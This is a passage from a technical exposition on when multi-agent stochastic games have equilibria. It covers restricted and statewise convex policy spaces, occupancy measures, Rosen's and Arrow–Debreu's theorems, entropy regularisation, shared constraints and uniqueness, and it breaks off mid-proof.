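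The tied-policy game from the last section has no equilibrium, so it shows where each method stops working. The row player plays U with probability $p$ in both of its states, and the column player plays L with probability $q$ in all three of its states. The column player's payoff, which the row player loses, is

$$V_{\text{col}}=(1-p)\,q^2+p\,(1-q)^2.$$

### Convex sets of best responses

By Lemma 1 of Bowling and Veloso, a restricted equilibrium exists if every player's restricted policy space is convex and each player's restricted best responses form a convex set whatever policies the others use. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem in the same way as for quasi-concave payoffs.

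This condition is weaker than quasi-concavity, which requires the policies worth at least $t$ to form a convex set for every $t$. Lemma 1 requires this only for the highest $t$ that the player can reach. A payoff with one high peak and one low peak is not quasi-concave, but it has only one best response. The condition fails if the other players can change which of two separate peaks is higher, because the peaks are equally high for some choice of the other players' policies. The column player's payoff in the tied-policy game has two such peaks, at $q=0$ and $q=1$, which tie at $p=\tfrac12$.

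Kakutani's theorem still applies if we choose only a non-empty convex subset of the best responses to each joint policy, as long as the map from joint policies to these subsets has a closed graph. Roch and Wang use such a subset for average reward. For discounted reward, a good choice is the set of policies that are best responses from every state, not only from the start state.

### Policies that are best from every state

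A restricted equilibrium exists if rewards are discounted and every restricted policy space is statewise convex (Bowling and Veloso, Theorem 2). The theorem covers minimum exploration, forbidden actions and a separate KL limit in each state.

The proof starts by combining two policies $x$ and $y$ of one player, with the other players' policies fixed. Let $V^x(s)$ and $V^y(s)$ be the values of $x$ and $y$ from each state $s$. Let $z$ copy $x$ in the states where $V^x(s)\ge V^y(s)$ and $y$ in the others. The policy $z$ is in the player's space because the player can choose its probabilities in each state independently.

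Let $W(s)$ be the larger of $V^x(s)$ and $V^y(s)$. Following $z$ for one step and then receiving $W$ of the next state is worth at least $W(s)$, because $z$ takes the step that the better policy at $s$ would take, and $W$ is at least that policy's value at the next state. By repeating the argument, we get the same bound for following $z$ for any number of steps before receiving $W$. Discounting makes the final $W$ term negligible as the number of steps grows, so $z$ does at least as well as both $x$ and $y$ from every state.

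Because the policy space is compact, some policy maximises the sum of the values from all states. If another policy did better from one state, combining the two would raise the sum, which is impossible. So this policy is best from every state.

The policies that are best from every state also form a convex set. Any two of them have the same value $V(s)$ in each state $s$. Taking one step with either and then receiving $V$ is worth $V(s)$, so the same is true of their average. A policy's values are the only solution to these one-step equations, so the average has value $V(s)$ too. The best-response map has a closed graph because these policies are exactly the ones that maximise the sum, which is continuous in the joint policy.

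Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, had used nearly the same argument for players with unrestricted policies who minimise discounted costs. Given the others' joint policy, a player's lowest possible costs from all states are the unique solution of a system of equations. In each state, the action probabilities that achieve the lowest cost form a convex set, because the cost of a single step is linear in them. Kakutani's theorem then gives an equilibrium.

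Fink's remark that one could confine the proof to "any closed convex subset" of the joint policies, and so also cover constrained games, is too broad. The tied policies form such a subset, and the tied-policy game has no equilibrium. The proof minimises separately for each player and state, so it works for subsets that are products over players and states. Restricted to those subsets, Fink's remark is Theorem 2 of Bowling and Veloso.

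Multi-turn conversations, which the last section left open, also have convex sets of this kind. Suppose two policies each hold a separate conversation with a user, starting from the same prompt, and a preference model compares the finished transcripts. If the opposing policy is fixed, every finished transcript has a fixed expected score, so each player faces an ordinary decision process with one reward at the end. If the players can use all policies and the conversations have limited length, an equilibrium exists, even though the payoff is not concave in the next-word probabilities.

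Most restrictions that make learning feasible in large problems fall outside Theorem 2 because they link a player's choices in different states. Bowling and Veloso's other theorems allow such links but restrict the game instead.

### Restricting the game instead of the policies

| Game | Condition on the policy spaces | Reward | Bowling and Veloso's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stochastic game (Theorem 2) | Statewise convex | Discounted | Robots that choose a direction only when all of them are at hallway intersections |
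| No player affects the transitions (Theorem 3) | Convex | Discounted or average | Instruments on a space probe with a fixed trajectory |
| One player controls the transitions (Theorem 4) | Statewise convex for that player, convex for the others | Discounted | A rail company that builds lines and a rival that uses trucks |
| All players receive the same reward (Theorem 5) | Compact | Discounted or average | Routers that all try to maximise a network's traffic |

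When no player affects the transitions, the frequency of each state is fixed. A player's payoff is then a weighted sum of one-state payoffs with fixed weights, so it is linear in the player's own policy. Bowling and Veloso prove this case with Lemma 1, but Rosen's theorem applies to it directly.

When one player controls the transitions, the others still have linear payoffs, because their actions don't affect which states occur. Only the controlling player's payoff can be non-concave, and for that player the proof uses the policies that are best from every state.

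The tied-policy game has no equilibrium because the column player, who alone controls the transitions, has tied policies. If the column player can choose its probabilities freely in each state while the row player's policies stay tied, Theorem 4 guarantees an equilibrium. The column player's best plan is to repeat its first choice, which earns $1-p$ after L and $p$ after R. In equilibrium, that first choice is L with probability 1/2, and the row player plays $p=\tfrac12$. The row player's payoff is then $-\tfrac12$ whatever it does, and the column player cannot earn more than 1/2.

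The conditions in the table are sufficient but not necessary. If the row player can instead choose freely in each state while the column player's policies stay tied, none of the four theorems covers the game. It still has an equilibrium, in which the row player plays U in the left state and D in the right state and never loses anything.

In team games, where all players receive the same reward, an equilibrium can be shown to exist without a fixed-point theorem. The players' policy spaces are compact and the value is continuous, so some joint policy gives the highest common value. No player can improve on it by changing only its own policy, so it is an equilibrium. This argument does not require convex policy spaces, so it covers deterministic policies, tied policies and neural networks with bounded weights. If the row player in the tied-policy game received the column player's reward instead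 of its negative, "always D" and "always L" would be an equilibrium that gives each player 1.

The same argument works for potential games. Players' rewards may differ in these games, but whenever one player changes its policy, a single function of the joint policy changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Any joint policy that maximises this function is an equilibrium. Barakat and colleagues warn that, unless the players share one reward, this condition usually restricts the transitions strongly.

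### Describing policies by the states they visit

The occupancy measure of player $i$ is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state $s$ and takes each action $a$ there:

$$\lambda_i(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_{i,t}=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Dividing $\lambda_i(s,a)$ by the total frequency of state $s$ gives back the policy's action probabilities in every state that play visits. If $r_i(s,a)$ is the player's expected reward when the others follow their policies, its value is

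$$V_i=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\lambda_i(s,a)\,r_i(s,a),$$

which is linear in $\lambda_i$. In the repeat-your-choice example, the average of the occupancy measures of "always A" and "always B" belongs to the policy that tosses a coin once and then repeats the result, so averaging no longer lowers the payoff.

Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Markov Games*, set out which occupancy measures a player can produce. They are non-negative and satisfy one equation for each state $s'$:

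$$\sum_a\lambda_i(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P_i(s'|s,a)\,\lambda_i(s,a).$$

Here $\mu_0(s')$ is the probability that play starts in $s'$, and $P_i$ gives the transition probabilities that player $i$ faces. Visits to a state must equal starts there plus transitions into it. These equations are linear, so the feasible occupancy measures form a convex set. But $P_i$ depends on the other players' policies, so the set changes when their policies do.

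The general form of Rosen's theorem allows shared constraints but requires the set of feasible joint choices to be convex. If we treat this dependence as a shared constraint, that set is not convex in general. In a game with two players, two states and two actions, Gemp and colleagues found two feasible points whose midpoint is not feasible.

The theorem that Arrow and Debreu used in 1954 does apply, because it lets each player's convex set vary continuously with the others' choices. Suppose play starts in every state with positive probability. Then every state has a positive frequency, so the policies are continuous functions of the occupancy measures, and each player's feasible set varies continuously with the other players' measures. Each player's payoff is linear in their own measure, so an equilibrium exists. The argument also works for statewise convex policy spaces and for payoffs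 that are concave, but not linear, in the player's own measure.

Rosen's theorem can't be applied directly to the probabilities that tied policies produce, because they don't form a convex set. If the column player in the tied-policy game starts with L with probability $q$, it plays L twice with probability $q^2$. The points $(q,q^2)$ include $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but no tied policy produces their midpoint, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

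### Where Rosen's theorem applies to occupancy measures directly

Rosen's theorem applies directly if the other players cannot change a player's feasible set, as in games where one player controls the transitions. That player chooses an occupancy measure $\lambda_1$ from a fixed set, and the others choose policies. The frequency of a state and joint action is then $\lambda_1(s,a_1)$ times the other players' action probabilities, so every payoff is linear in each player's own choice. A statewise convex policy space gives a convex set of occupancy measures, so this argument also proves Bowling and Veloso's Theorem 4.

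The other example is a game with independent chains, where only a player's own actions and chance affect its state. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023) studies such games with average reward. In one of its examples, households with solar panels and batteries decide each day how much energy to use. A household's state is the energy in its battery, which depends on its own use and the local weather. The households affect one another only through the price of energy, which depends on how much they all buy.

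Let $\rho_j(s_j,a_j)$ be the long-run share of time that player $j$ spends in state $s_j$ taking action $a_j$. Qin and Etesami assume that under every policy each player's state settles into a stable long-run pattern. Player $i$'s average reward is then

$$V_i=\sum_{s,a}r_i(s,a)\prod_{j}\rho_j(s_j,a_j),$$

where $s$ and $a$ list all players' states and actions. As in a one-state game, this is linear in each player's own measure, and each player chooses from a fixed convex and compact set. All of Rosen's conditions hold.

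This formula assumes average reward. Suppose two players both start in state A and move permanently to state B after one step. With $\gamma=0.9$, each has a discounted frequency of 0.1 in state A, and the product is 0.01. But they are always in A at the same time, so their joint frequency there is 0.1. With discounting, the formula therefore doesn't give the payoff from the players' separate occupancy measures. The conversation game avoids this problem because a partial transcript shows how many turns have passed, and the only reward comes at the end.

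In a mean-field game, players also cannot change the set that others choose from, because the population is so large that one agent's choices do not affect its behaviour. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, consider games where rewards and transitions depend on the population only through a few summary numbers, such as the traffic on each road. If these numbers are fixed for every time step, an agent's best occupancy measures form a convex set. They apply Kakutani's theorem to the sequence of summary numbers and find that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions, the horizon is finite, and rewards and transitions vary continuously with these numbers.

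### From gradients to an equilibrium

Each player's gradient gives the direction in which changing its own policy raises its payoff fastest. Stacking these gradients gives the pseudogradient $v(\pi)$. A joint policy $\pi^*$ is first-order stationary if no player can improve to first order:

$$\langle v(\pi^*),\,\pi-\pi^*\rangle\le 0\quad\text{for every joint policy }\pi.$$

Stationary joint policies are easy to find in theory. Consider the map that takes a small step along the pseudogradient and then returns to the nearest point in the policy space:

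$$\pi\ \mapsto\ \operatorname{Proj}_{\Pi}\big(\pi+\eta\,v(\pi)\big).$$

The map's fixed points are exactly the stationary joint policies. If the policy space is compact and convex and the gradients are continuous, the map is continuous. It then has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, the special case of Kakutani's theorem for single-valued functions, even if the payoffs are not concave.

Every equilibrium is stationary, but a stationary point can also be a minimum of some player's payoff. Barakat and colleagues exclude this with an inequality called gradient domination, which holds for each player $i$ and each alternative policy $\pi_i'$:

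$$u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\ \le\ C\,\max_{\tilde\pi_i}\ \langle\nabla_{\pi_i}u_i(\pi),\,\tilde\pi_i-\pi_i\rangle.$$

The left side is the player's gain from the alternative, and the right side is a constant times the largest gain that the gradient predicts. At a stationary point the right side is 0, so no player can gain and the point is an equilibrium.

For ordinary rewards, the inequality follows from the form of the gradient. The slope in the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to the frequency of $s$ times the long-run value of taking $a$ there. If no allowed change in the policy has a positive slope, the player already uses only the best actions in every state it visits, and by the combining argument above, no other policy does better. For other payoffs that are concave in the occupancy measures, Barakat and colleagues replace the payoff with its linear approximation,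 which is never below the true payoff because the payoff is concave. The approximation acts like an ordinary reward, so the same inequality applies.

The proof makes three assumptions:

- Each payoff is differentiable and jointly concave in all the players' occupancy measures.
- Every joint policy visits every state with positive frequency, which holds if play can start in any state.
- Each player can use all policies.

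Without the assumption about visits, a player can be stuck at a bad stationary point. Suppose a player starts in a state where it can "stay" or "go", both with reward 0. Going moves it permanently to a second state, where "work" earns 1 per step and "rest" earns 0. Suppose also that the player's policy is to always stay in the first state and always rest in the second. Going more often gains nothing because the player would then rest, and changing the policy to work more often gains nothing because the player never reaches the second state. The slope of its return is therefore 0 in both directions, although going and then always working is worth 9 when $\gamma=0.9$.

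The constant $C$ is at most $1/((1-\gamma)\rho_{\min})$, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest start probability of any state. With $\gamma=0.9$ and ten equally likely start states, this bound is 100. So at a joint policy where the gradients predict gains of up to 0.001, a player could still gain 0.1 by changing its own policy.

For ordinary rewards, this is a new proof of Fink's theorem. It extends to statewise convex policy spaces, because the player still chooses the best available probabilities in each state separately. Tied policies don't allow this. In the tied-policy game, the slopes of the players' payoffs are

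$$\frac{\partial V_{\text{row}}}{\partial p}=2q-1,\qquad \frac{\partial V_{\text{col}}}{\partial q}=2(q-p),$$

and both are 0 at $p=q=\tfrac12$. Brouwer's theorem finds this point, but it is not an equilibrium, because $q=\tfrac12$ gives the column player its lowest payoff against $p=\tfrac12$. Play visits all three states, so the tie between them is what makes gradient domination fail.

### Convex Markov games

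Fink's proof does not cover payoffs that are nonlinear in the occupancy measures, such as a reward for varied behaviour. Gemp and colleagues introduced convex Markov games, in which each payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own occupancy measure, and proved that every such game has an equilibrium.

Their proof uses a theorem by Debreu that requires the sets of best responses to be contractible rather than convex. A set is contractible if one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving the set. All convex sets are contractible, and so are many others. In a convex Markov game, the best responses form a convex set of occupancy measures. The corresponding set of policies may not be convex, but it is still contractible.

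The repeat-your-choice example has such a bent set. Its policies are points $(p,q_1,q_2)$ in a cube, where $p$ is the probability of first choosing A, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of choosing A after A and after B. The best responses from the start state form a path along three edges of the cube, from "always A" at $(1,1,1)$ to $(1,1,0)$, then to $(0,1,0)$, and then to "always B" at $(0,0,0)$. The path is not convex, but it is contractible, because it can be shrunk along itself to a single point. Tying the policies leaves only the diagonal $p=q_1=q_2$, which meets the path only at its two ends. Two separate points are not contractible, so Debreu's theorem does not apply to the tied column player.

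*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* also uses contractibility, but of the set of allowed joint strategies rather than the sets of best responses.

For convex Markov games, the proof by Gemp and colleagues makes no assumption about which states play visits, and it needs payoffs to be continuous but not differentiable. Barakat and colleagues assume differentiable payoffs. An entropy or KL term in the occupancy measure may violate this assumption unless every player must explore, because its slope can be infinite where a frequency is 0. The gradient proof by Barakat and colleagues allows payoffs that depend on all the players' occupancy measures, such as a penalty on a robot whose visits differ from its team's average. It also shows that every stationary point is an equilibrium, which matters for learners that follow gradients.

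Barakat and colleagues then conclude that a single joint policy is an equilibrium from every start state. This is true for ordinary rewards, but it can fail for other concave payoffs, even with one player. Suppose the player's payoff is minus the squared difference between one half and the share of discounted time it spends in state B. In state A it chooses the probability $\delta$ of moving to B at each step, and it never leaves B. From a third state, play moves to A or B with equal probability. With $\gamma=0.9$, the only best $\delta$ is about 0.11 if play starts in A, but about 0.014 if play starts in the third state. Their limit argument gives an equilibrium for each start state separately, and these need not be the same policy.

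### Drawing a whole policy at the start

A game in which the players may use mixtures of policies has an equilibrium whenever the policy spaces are compact and the values are continuous.

In the tied-policy game, let the column player draw "always L" with probability $w$ and "always R" otherwise. The column player's payoff is $w(1-p)+(1-w)p$, which is linear in $w$. The equilibrium is $w=p=\tfrac12$, and the row player's payoff is $-\tfrac12$, the same as when the column player's policies are untied. In both cases the column player's second choice always matches its first. An untied player can do this because the state shows its first choice, and a player that draws a policy does it by following that policy.

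An equilibrium in distributions over policies is better suited to a designer who trains a population of policies than to a learner with a single policy. Gemp and colleagues look for equilibria in single policies because learning a distribution over a continuum of policies would require function approximation or a grid over the policy space.

The opponents' limitations also matter. The row player can tell from the state which policy the column player drew, since the left state occurs only after L. It loses 1/2 only because its tied policy cannot use this information.

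### Adding an entropy or KL term

A designer can also add a term to the payoffs that is concave enough to outweigh their curvature. Suppose that the column player in the tied-policy game receives, once per play, a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, $H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$. The second derivative of its payoff is then

$$2-\frac{\tau}{q(1-q)}\ \le\ 2-4\tau,$$

because $q(1-q)$ is at most 1/4. If $\tau\ge\tfrac12$, the payoff is concave in $q$ for every $p$. The row player's payoff is linear, so Rosen's theorem applies, and the equilibrium is $p=q=\tfrac12$.

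No equilibrium exists when $\tau<\tfrac12$. If $q>\tfrac12$, the row player's best response is $p=1$, and the column player would then gain by switching to $1-q$, which has the same bonus. The case $q<\tfrac12$ is symmetric. The choice $q=\tfrac12$ can be a best response only to $p=\tfrac12$, but there the column player's payoff has a positive second derivative in $q$, so the column player would gain by moving away.

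The same threshold holds for a KL penalty towards any reference policy that gives both actions positive probability, because the penalty differs from the negative entropy only by terms that are linear in $q$. With a strict KL limit instead of a penalty, the game still has no equilibrium. If the column player must keep $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, its payoff is still strictly convex on that interval, so only the two ends can be best responses.

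Adding the bonus creates an equilibrium of the game with the bonus, which is a different game from the original. In the original game, a player can gain at most $\tau$ times the range of the bonus by deviating from this equilibrium. Here $\tau=\tfrac12$, so the bound is $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or about 0.35, and the column player's actual gain is 0.25.

In games with long horizons, the entropy weight that guarantees concavity can be very large. Barakat and colleagues bound how fast a player's gradient can change when its own policy changes. For ordinary rewards of at most 1, the bound is $3|\mathcal A_i|/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $|\mathcal A_i|$ is the player's number of actions. With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, this is 6,000. An entropy bonus summed over all states with a weight of 6,000 is therefore enough to make the payoff concave, but the discounted rewards add up to at most 10. Smaller weights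 are often enough, as in the tied-policy game, but one has to prove this for each game.

Gemp and colleagues add a small bonus, $\tau$ times the entropy of the player's occupancy measure, to make approximate equilibria easier to compute. This bonus does not generally make the payoff concave in the policy. At an exact equilibrium of the game with the bonus, no player can gain more than $\tau\ln(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A_i|)$ in the original game by changing policy, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. For ten states, four actions and $\tau=0.01$, this bound is about 0.04.

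They also add terms temporarily. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they first rewarded players for imitating human play, then removed this reward step by step. The resulting policies stayed close to human play, earned more per player, and reduced what each player could gain by deviating by a factor of about a thousand. This can work because the repeated game has an equilibrium without the extra term, whereas the tied-policy game loses its equilibrium once the weight on the extra term falls below 1/2.

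## Constraints that tie the players' policies together

So far, each learner has had a fixed set of policies, whatever the others did. Under some restrictions, though, the policies open to one learner depend on what the others choose. If several robots share one energy budget, the energy one robot uses is no longer available to the rest. If two cars must keep their collision rate below a limit, how often one may enter a crossing depends on how often the other does.

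Let $R$ again be the set of allowed joint strategies. A player's allowed set contains the strategies that keep the joint strategy in $R$, given what the others have chosen. In the equilibrium of Rosen's Theorem 1, each player considers only changes within its allowed set. This is now usually called a generalised Nash equilibrium.

In their survey *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2007), Facchinei and Kanzow report an objection by the economist Ichiishi. A player can't know which strategies are open to it until the others have chosen, and the others face the same problem, so a problem of this kind is not really a game. Facchinei and Kanzow answer that a designer can still compute an equilibrium and impose it. In one of their examples, engineers set the power of broadband lines that interfere with one another, and "no one is really playing a game". A designer who trains all the policies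 together is in the same position. Learners who train separately need some other way to keep their joint policy inside $R$.

Under a shared constraint, no player can make a change that breaks any limit. If each limit applies to only one player, a game can have no equilibrium, as *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* shows. Two players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and each wants its own number to be as small as possible. Player 1's limit requires player 2's number to be at least 1/2, and player 2's limit requires player 1's number to be at least 1/2. Wherever both limits hold, player 1 can drop to 0 without breaking its own limit, so there is no equilibrium. If both limits applied to both players, $(1/2,1/2)$ would be an equilibrium.

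### Rosen's condition and the Arrow–Debreu condition

Rosen requires the allowed joint strategies to form a convex set. A joint budget meets this condition in a one-state game, because each player's expected spending is linear in its own action probabilities. A cap on the average total energy purchases of Qin and Etesami's households with batteries would also meet it, because each household's average purchase is linear in its own occupancy measure.

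A limit on collisions does not give a convex set of joint policies. Suppose two cars enter a crossing with probabilities $x$ and $y$, and the chance that both enter, $xy$, must be at most 0.1. The pairs $(1,0.1)$ and $(0.1,1)$ are allowed, but at their midpoint, $(0.55,0.55)$, the chance is about 0.30. Facchinei and Kanzow warn that joint convexity is a strong assumption, likely to hold in practice only for linear constraints.

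The theorem that Arrow and Debreu used in 1954 does cover the cars, because its conditions concern each player's allowed set rather than $R$ as a whole. The first car may choose any probability from 0 to the smaller of $0.1/y$ and 1. This interval always contains 0, and its upper end moves continuously with $y$. If both cars want to enter as often as possible, every pair with $xy=0.1$ is an equilibrium.

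In Calderón and Cotrina's half-disc example, a player's allowed set jumps even though $R$ is convex. This cannot happen when $R$ is defined by linear constraints. According to Calderón and Cotrina, Ponstein proved that in that case Rosen's theorem follows from the Arrow–Debreu theorem.

The reduction of Rosen's theorem to a two-player game finds only some of the equilibria, because Rosen's sum of payoffs weights the original players equally.

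### How weights select an equilibrium

Facchinei and Kanzow give an example with many equilibria. Two players choose $x$ and $y$ subject to $x+y\le 1$, and their payoffs are $-(x-1)^2$ and $-(y-\tfrac12)^2$. Player 1's payoff is highest at $x=1$ and player 2's at $y=\tfrac12$, but the constraint does not allow both. Every point $(x,1-x)$ with $x$ between 1/2 and 1 is an equilibrium. If $x$ were below 1/2, then $y=1-x$ would be above 1/2, and player 2 would gain by lowering it.

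At each equilibrium, a player's Lagrange multiplier for the constraint is the rate at which the player's payoff would rise if the limit were loosened slightly for that player alone. The multiplier is $\lambda_1=2(1-x)$ for player 1 and $\lambda_2=2(\tfrac12-y)=2x-1$ for player 2.

Rosen used the multipliers to single out particular equilibria. For positive weights $r_1,\dots,r_n$, a normalised equilibrium is a generalised equilibrium at which one number $\lambda\ge0$ per constraint gives every player's multiplier:

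$$\lambda_i=\frac{\lambda}{r_i}\quad\text{for every player } i.$$

Rosen proved that a normalised equilibrium exists for every choice of positive weights, as Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016) recall in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*. The proof of Theorem 1 gives this result if each payoff in Rosen's sum is multiplied by its weight.

In the example, the condition is $r_1\cdot 2(1-x)=r_2(2x-1)$, which gives

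$$x=\frac{2r_1+r_2}{2r_1+2r_2}.$$

Equal weights select $(3/4,1/4)$, where both multipliers are 1/2. Doubling player 2's weight selects $(2/3,1/3)$. Each point strictly between the ends of the segment is selected by some pair of positive weights. No positive weights select the endpoints $(1/2,1/2)$ and $(1,0)$, because one multiplier is 0 there and the other is not.

A multiplier also works as a penalty per unit. If the penalty is 1/2 for each player, player 1 maximises $-(x-1)^2-x/2$ and chooses 3/4, while player 2 maximises $-(y-\tfrac12)^2-y/2$ and chooses 1/4. These choices satisfy the limit even though nobody enforces it. With unequal weights, the penalty per unit differs between players.

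Multiplying one player's payoff by a positive number does not change any player's best responses, so the set of equilibria stays the same. But Facchinei and Kanzow note that the normalised equilibrium changes, just as if the player's weight had changed. The scale of a learner's rewards is often arbitrary, so a designer who computes the equal-weight equilibrium may be dividing a shared resource according to those scales.

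Games with shared constraints typically have a continuum of equilibria. Facchinei and Kanzow show that, under standard regularity conditions, an equilibrium is never isolated if a shared constraint binds two players and both multipliers are positive. In an example from Altman and colleagues, players divide a resource such as bandwidth and each always wants a larger share, so every complete division is an equilibrium. Because each payoff depends only on the player's own share, the equal-weight normalised equilibrium is the division with the highest total payoff.

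### Limits on expected cost

In a stochastic game, a designer can attach a cost to events such as crashes and limit the expected discounted total. This total has the same form as a value, so it need not be convex in a player's own policy. Suppose the learner in the repeat-your-choice example incurs a cost of 1 when its two choices differ, and its expected cost can be at most 1/4. "Always A" and "always B" each have an expected cost of 0, but their state-by-state average has an expected cost of 1/2. So even a single learner's allowed policies may not form a convex set.

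Occupancy measures solve this problem for one player at a time. When the other players' policies are fixed, the expected cost is linear in the player's own occupancy measure, so the allowed measures form a convex set. The players' joint set is usually still not convex. In the one-state game with the two cars, for example, a player's occupancy measure is the same as its action probabilities, so switching to occupancy measures leaves the joint set unchanged.

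Altman and Shwartz proved in 2000 that constrained stochastic games have equilibria if each player, whatever the others do, has a policy that keeps its expected costs strictly below their limits. This slack makes each player's allowed set vary continuously with the others' policies. Mixing a little of an occupancy measure that has slack into any allowed one gives a measure that also has slack, so the policy that produces it stays within the limits after a small change in the others' policies. If play can start in every state, the Arrow–Debreu theorem then applies to occupancy measures, as it did without cost limits. The argument also works when each player has its own limits.

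It also covers a KL limit that weights each state by how often the learner visits it. This average divergence is convex in the learner's occupancy measure, and copying the reference always makes it 0, so any positive limit leaves slack. An equilibrium therefore exists if the reference gives every action a positive probability.

Under a shared safety limit, a player often has no policy that meets the limit with slack. One careful driver, for instance, can't always offset reckless ones. An equilibrium may then fail to exist, even in a game with one state. For example, suppose three robots stand in a circle and each chooses one of two corridors. A robot gains 1 if it chooses the same corridor as the robot before it and loses 1 if it chooses the same corridor as the robot after it. The robots jam if all three choose the same corridor, and the chance of a jam must not exceed $\varepsilon$.

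If $\varepsilon\ge 1/4$, there is an equilibrium in which every robot chooses each corridor with probability 1/2. The chance of a jam is then 1/4, and no robot can gain by changing its policy, because the other two are equally likely to be in either corridor.

If $\varepsilon<1/4$, there is no equilibrium. The proof is shortest for $\varepsilon=0$, where one robot must be certain to choose the first corridor and another certain to choose the second, while the third is free. The robots before and after the free robot are in different corridors, so the free robot joins the one before it. The robot that was joined now shares a corridor with the robot after it but not with the robot before it. It gains by switching, and the switch causes no jam. A longer check of cases gives the same result for every $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. There is also no slack at $\varepsilon=1/4$ when two robots choose evenly,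 because the chance of a jam is then 1/4 whatever the third does.

### Constraints that are concave for each player separately

The existence theorem in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* is meant for games without a jointly convex set or guaranteed slack. It writes each shared limit as $c_j(x)\ge\alpha_j$ and assumes the following:

- Each payoff and each $c_j$ is concave in each player's own strategy.
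- At every allowed joint strategy, each player has a direction of change in its own strategy that raises every $c_j$ whose limit is binding.

In the proof, the players choose best responses one after another, so the joint strategy never leaves the allowed region. The next step is the claim that each connected piece of this region is contractible, which would give a fixed point.

This last step does not hold in general, and neither does the theorem. Let player 1 choose a point $(a,b)$ and player 2 a point $(c,d)$ in the disc of radius 1 around the origin, with the shared limit $ac+bd\ge\tfrac12$. The limit keeps the points away from the centre and close to each other. Player 1 receives $bc-ad$, which is positive when its point lies anticlockwise from player 2's, and player 2 receives the negative of this. The payoffs and the shared limit are linear in each player's own point, and a player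 can always raise $ac+bd$ by moving in the direction of the other's point, so both assumptions hold.

Against $(c,d)$, player 1's best allowed payoff is $\sqrt{c^2+d^2-\tfrac14}$, and player 2's best against $(a,b)$ is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2-\tfrac14}$. In an equilibrium these payoffs would have to add up to 0, so both would be 0 and both points would lie at distance 1/2 from the origin. But then $ac+bd$ would be at most 1/4, which violates the shared constraint. The game has no equilibrium because each player always wants to be ahead of the other around the ring of allowed positions, and a ring can't be shrunk to a point within itself.

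The direction in the second assumption may lead out of the player's own strategy set, as it does at the edge of the disc. Requiring it to stay inside the set repairs the theorem, but the repaired theorem already follows from the Arrow–Debreu theorem. Under this requirement, every player has slack at every allowed joint strategy. If some player had no allowed response to certain strategies of the others, then as the others moved gradually towards those strategies, they would reach a point where the player still had an allowed response but no slack, which the requirement rules out. So every player always has an allowed response, and the Arrow–Debreu theorem applies.

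The original argument does work for two players who each choose a single number, such as the probability of one of two actions. In the paper's example, $(x-\tfrac12)(y-\tfrac12)$ must lie between 1/111 and 1/11. The allowed region has two separate pieces, and player 2 has no allowed response at $x=1/2$, so neither of the older theorems applies. Each piece still contains an equilibrium.

The paper's learning algorithm is for potential games, where existence is not in doubt. Each player follows the gradient of

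$$u_i(x)+\eta\sum_j\ln\big(c_j(x)-\alpha_j\big).$$

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the joint strategy approaches the boundary of a constraint, and the steps shrink near the boundary, so every joint strategy along the way satisfies the constraints. This is valuable when a constraint concerns safety. The players don't need to communicate, but they must start at a joint strategy strictly inside the constraints, and finding one can be NP-hard.

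If the payoffs and constraints are smooth and a stronger version of the second assumption holds, about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds are enough to reach a joint strategy from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$. Without shared constraints, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough. In a simulation where five players routed traffic through a network with two capacity limits, the players' possible gains from changing strategy fell to zero, and traffic stayed within both limits throughout.

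The paper also compares its algorithm with a method by Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) for stochastic games with a potential function and cost limits. That method needs a uniform slack condition and about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, and its intermediate policies may exceed the limits.

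## Checking whether the equilibrium is unique

A game that meets Rosen's conditions for existence may have many equilibria, and learners who train separately may end up in different ones. If one person has learned to choose Bach with one partner, and another has learned to choose Stravinsky with a different partner, both get 0 when they play each other. Rosen's paper also gives a condition under which a concave game has only one equilibrium. This condition depends on how each player's strategy changes the others' incentives, so checking it requires considering all the players together.

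### Diagonal strict concavity

Suppose each payoff is differentiable in the player's own strategy, and choose a positive weight $r_i$ for each player. The weighted pseudogradient stacks the players' own gradients:

$$g(x,r)=\big(r_1\nabla_1u_1(x),\ \dots,\ r_n\nabla_nu_n(x)\big).$$

The game is diagonally strictly concave for the weights $r$ if every two different joint strategies $x$ and $y$ satisfy

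$$(x-y)\cdot\big(g(x,r)-g(y,r)\big)<0.$$

With one player, diagonal strict concavity is ordinary strict concavity, which means that the slope falls as the player moves in any fixed direction. With several players, the weighted sum of the slopes must fall even when everyone moves at once. If $x$ and $y$ differ only in player $i$'s part, the condition reduces to strict concavity of $u_i$ in $x_i$, so diagonal strict concavity requires this for every player. But strict concavity of each $u_i$ in $x_i$ does not guarantee diagonal strict concavity. The terminology is misleading here, because the abstract of Rosen's paper states that every "strictly concave game" has a unique equilibrium, while the theorem requires diagonal strict concavity.

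*Theorem 2 (Rosen, 1965).* Suppose that each player has a separate convex strategy set, each payoff is concave and differentiable in the player's own strategy, and the game is diagonally strictly concave for some positive weights. Then the game has at most one equilibrium.

*The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) has a short proof for equal weights, which works for other weights too. Let $x$ and $y$ be two equilibria. At $x$, player $i$ cannot gain by moving towards $y_i$, and at $y$ it cannot gain by moving towards $x_i$:

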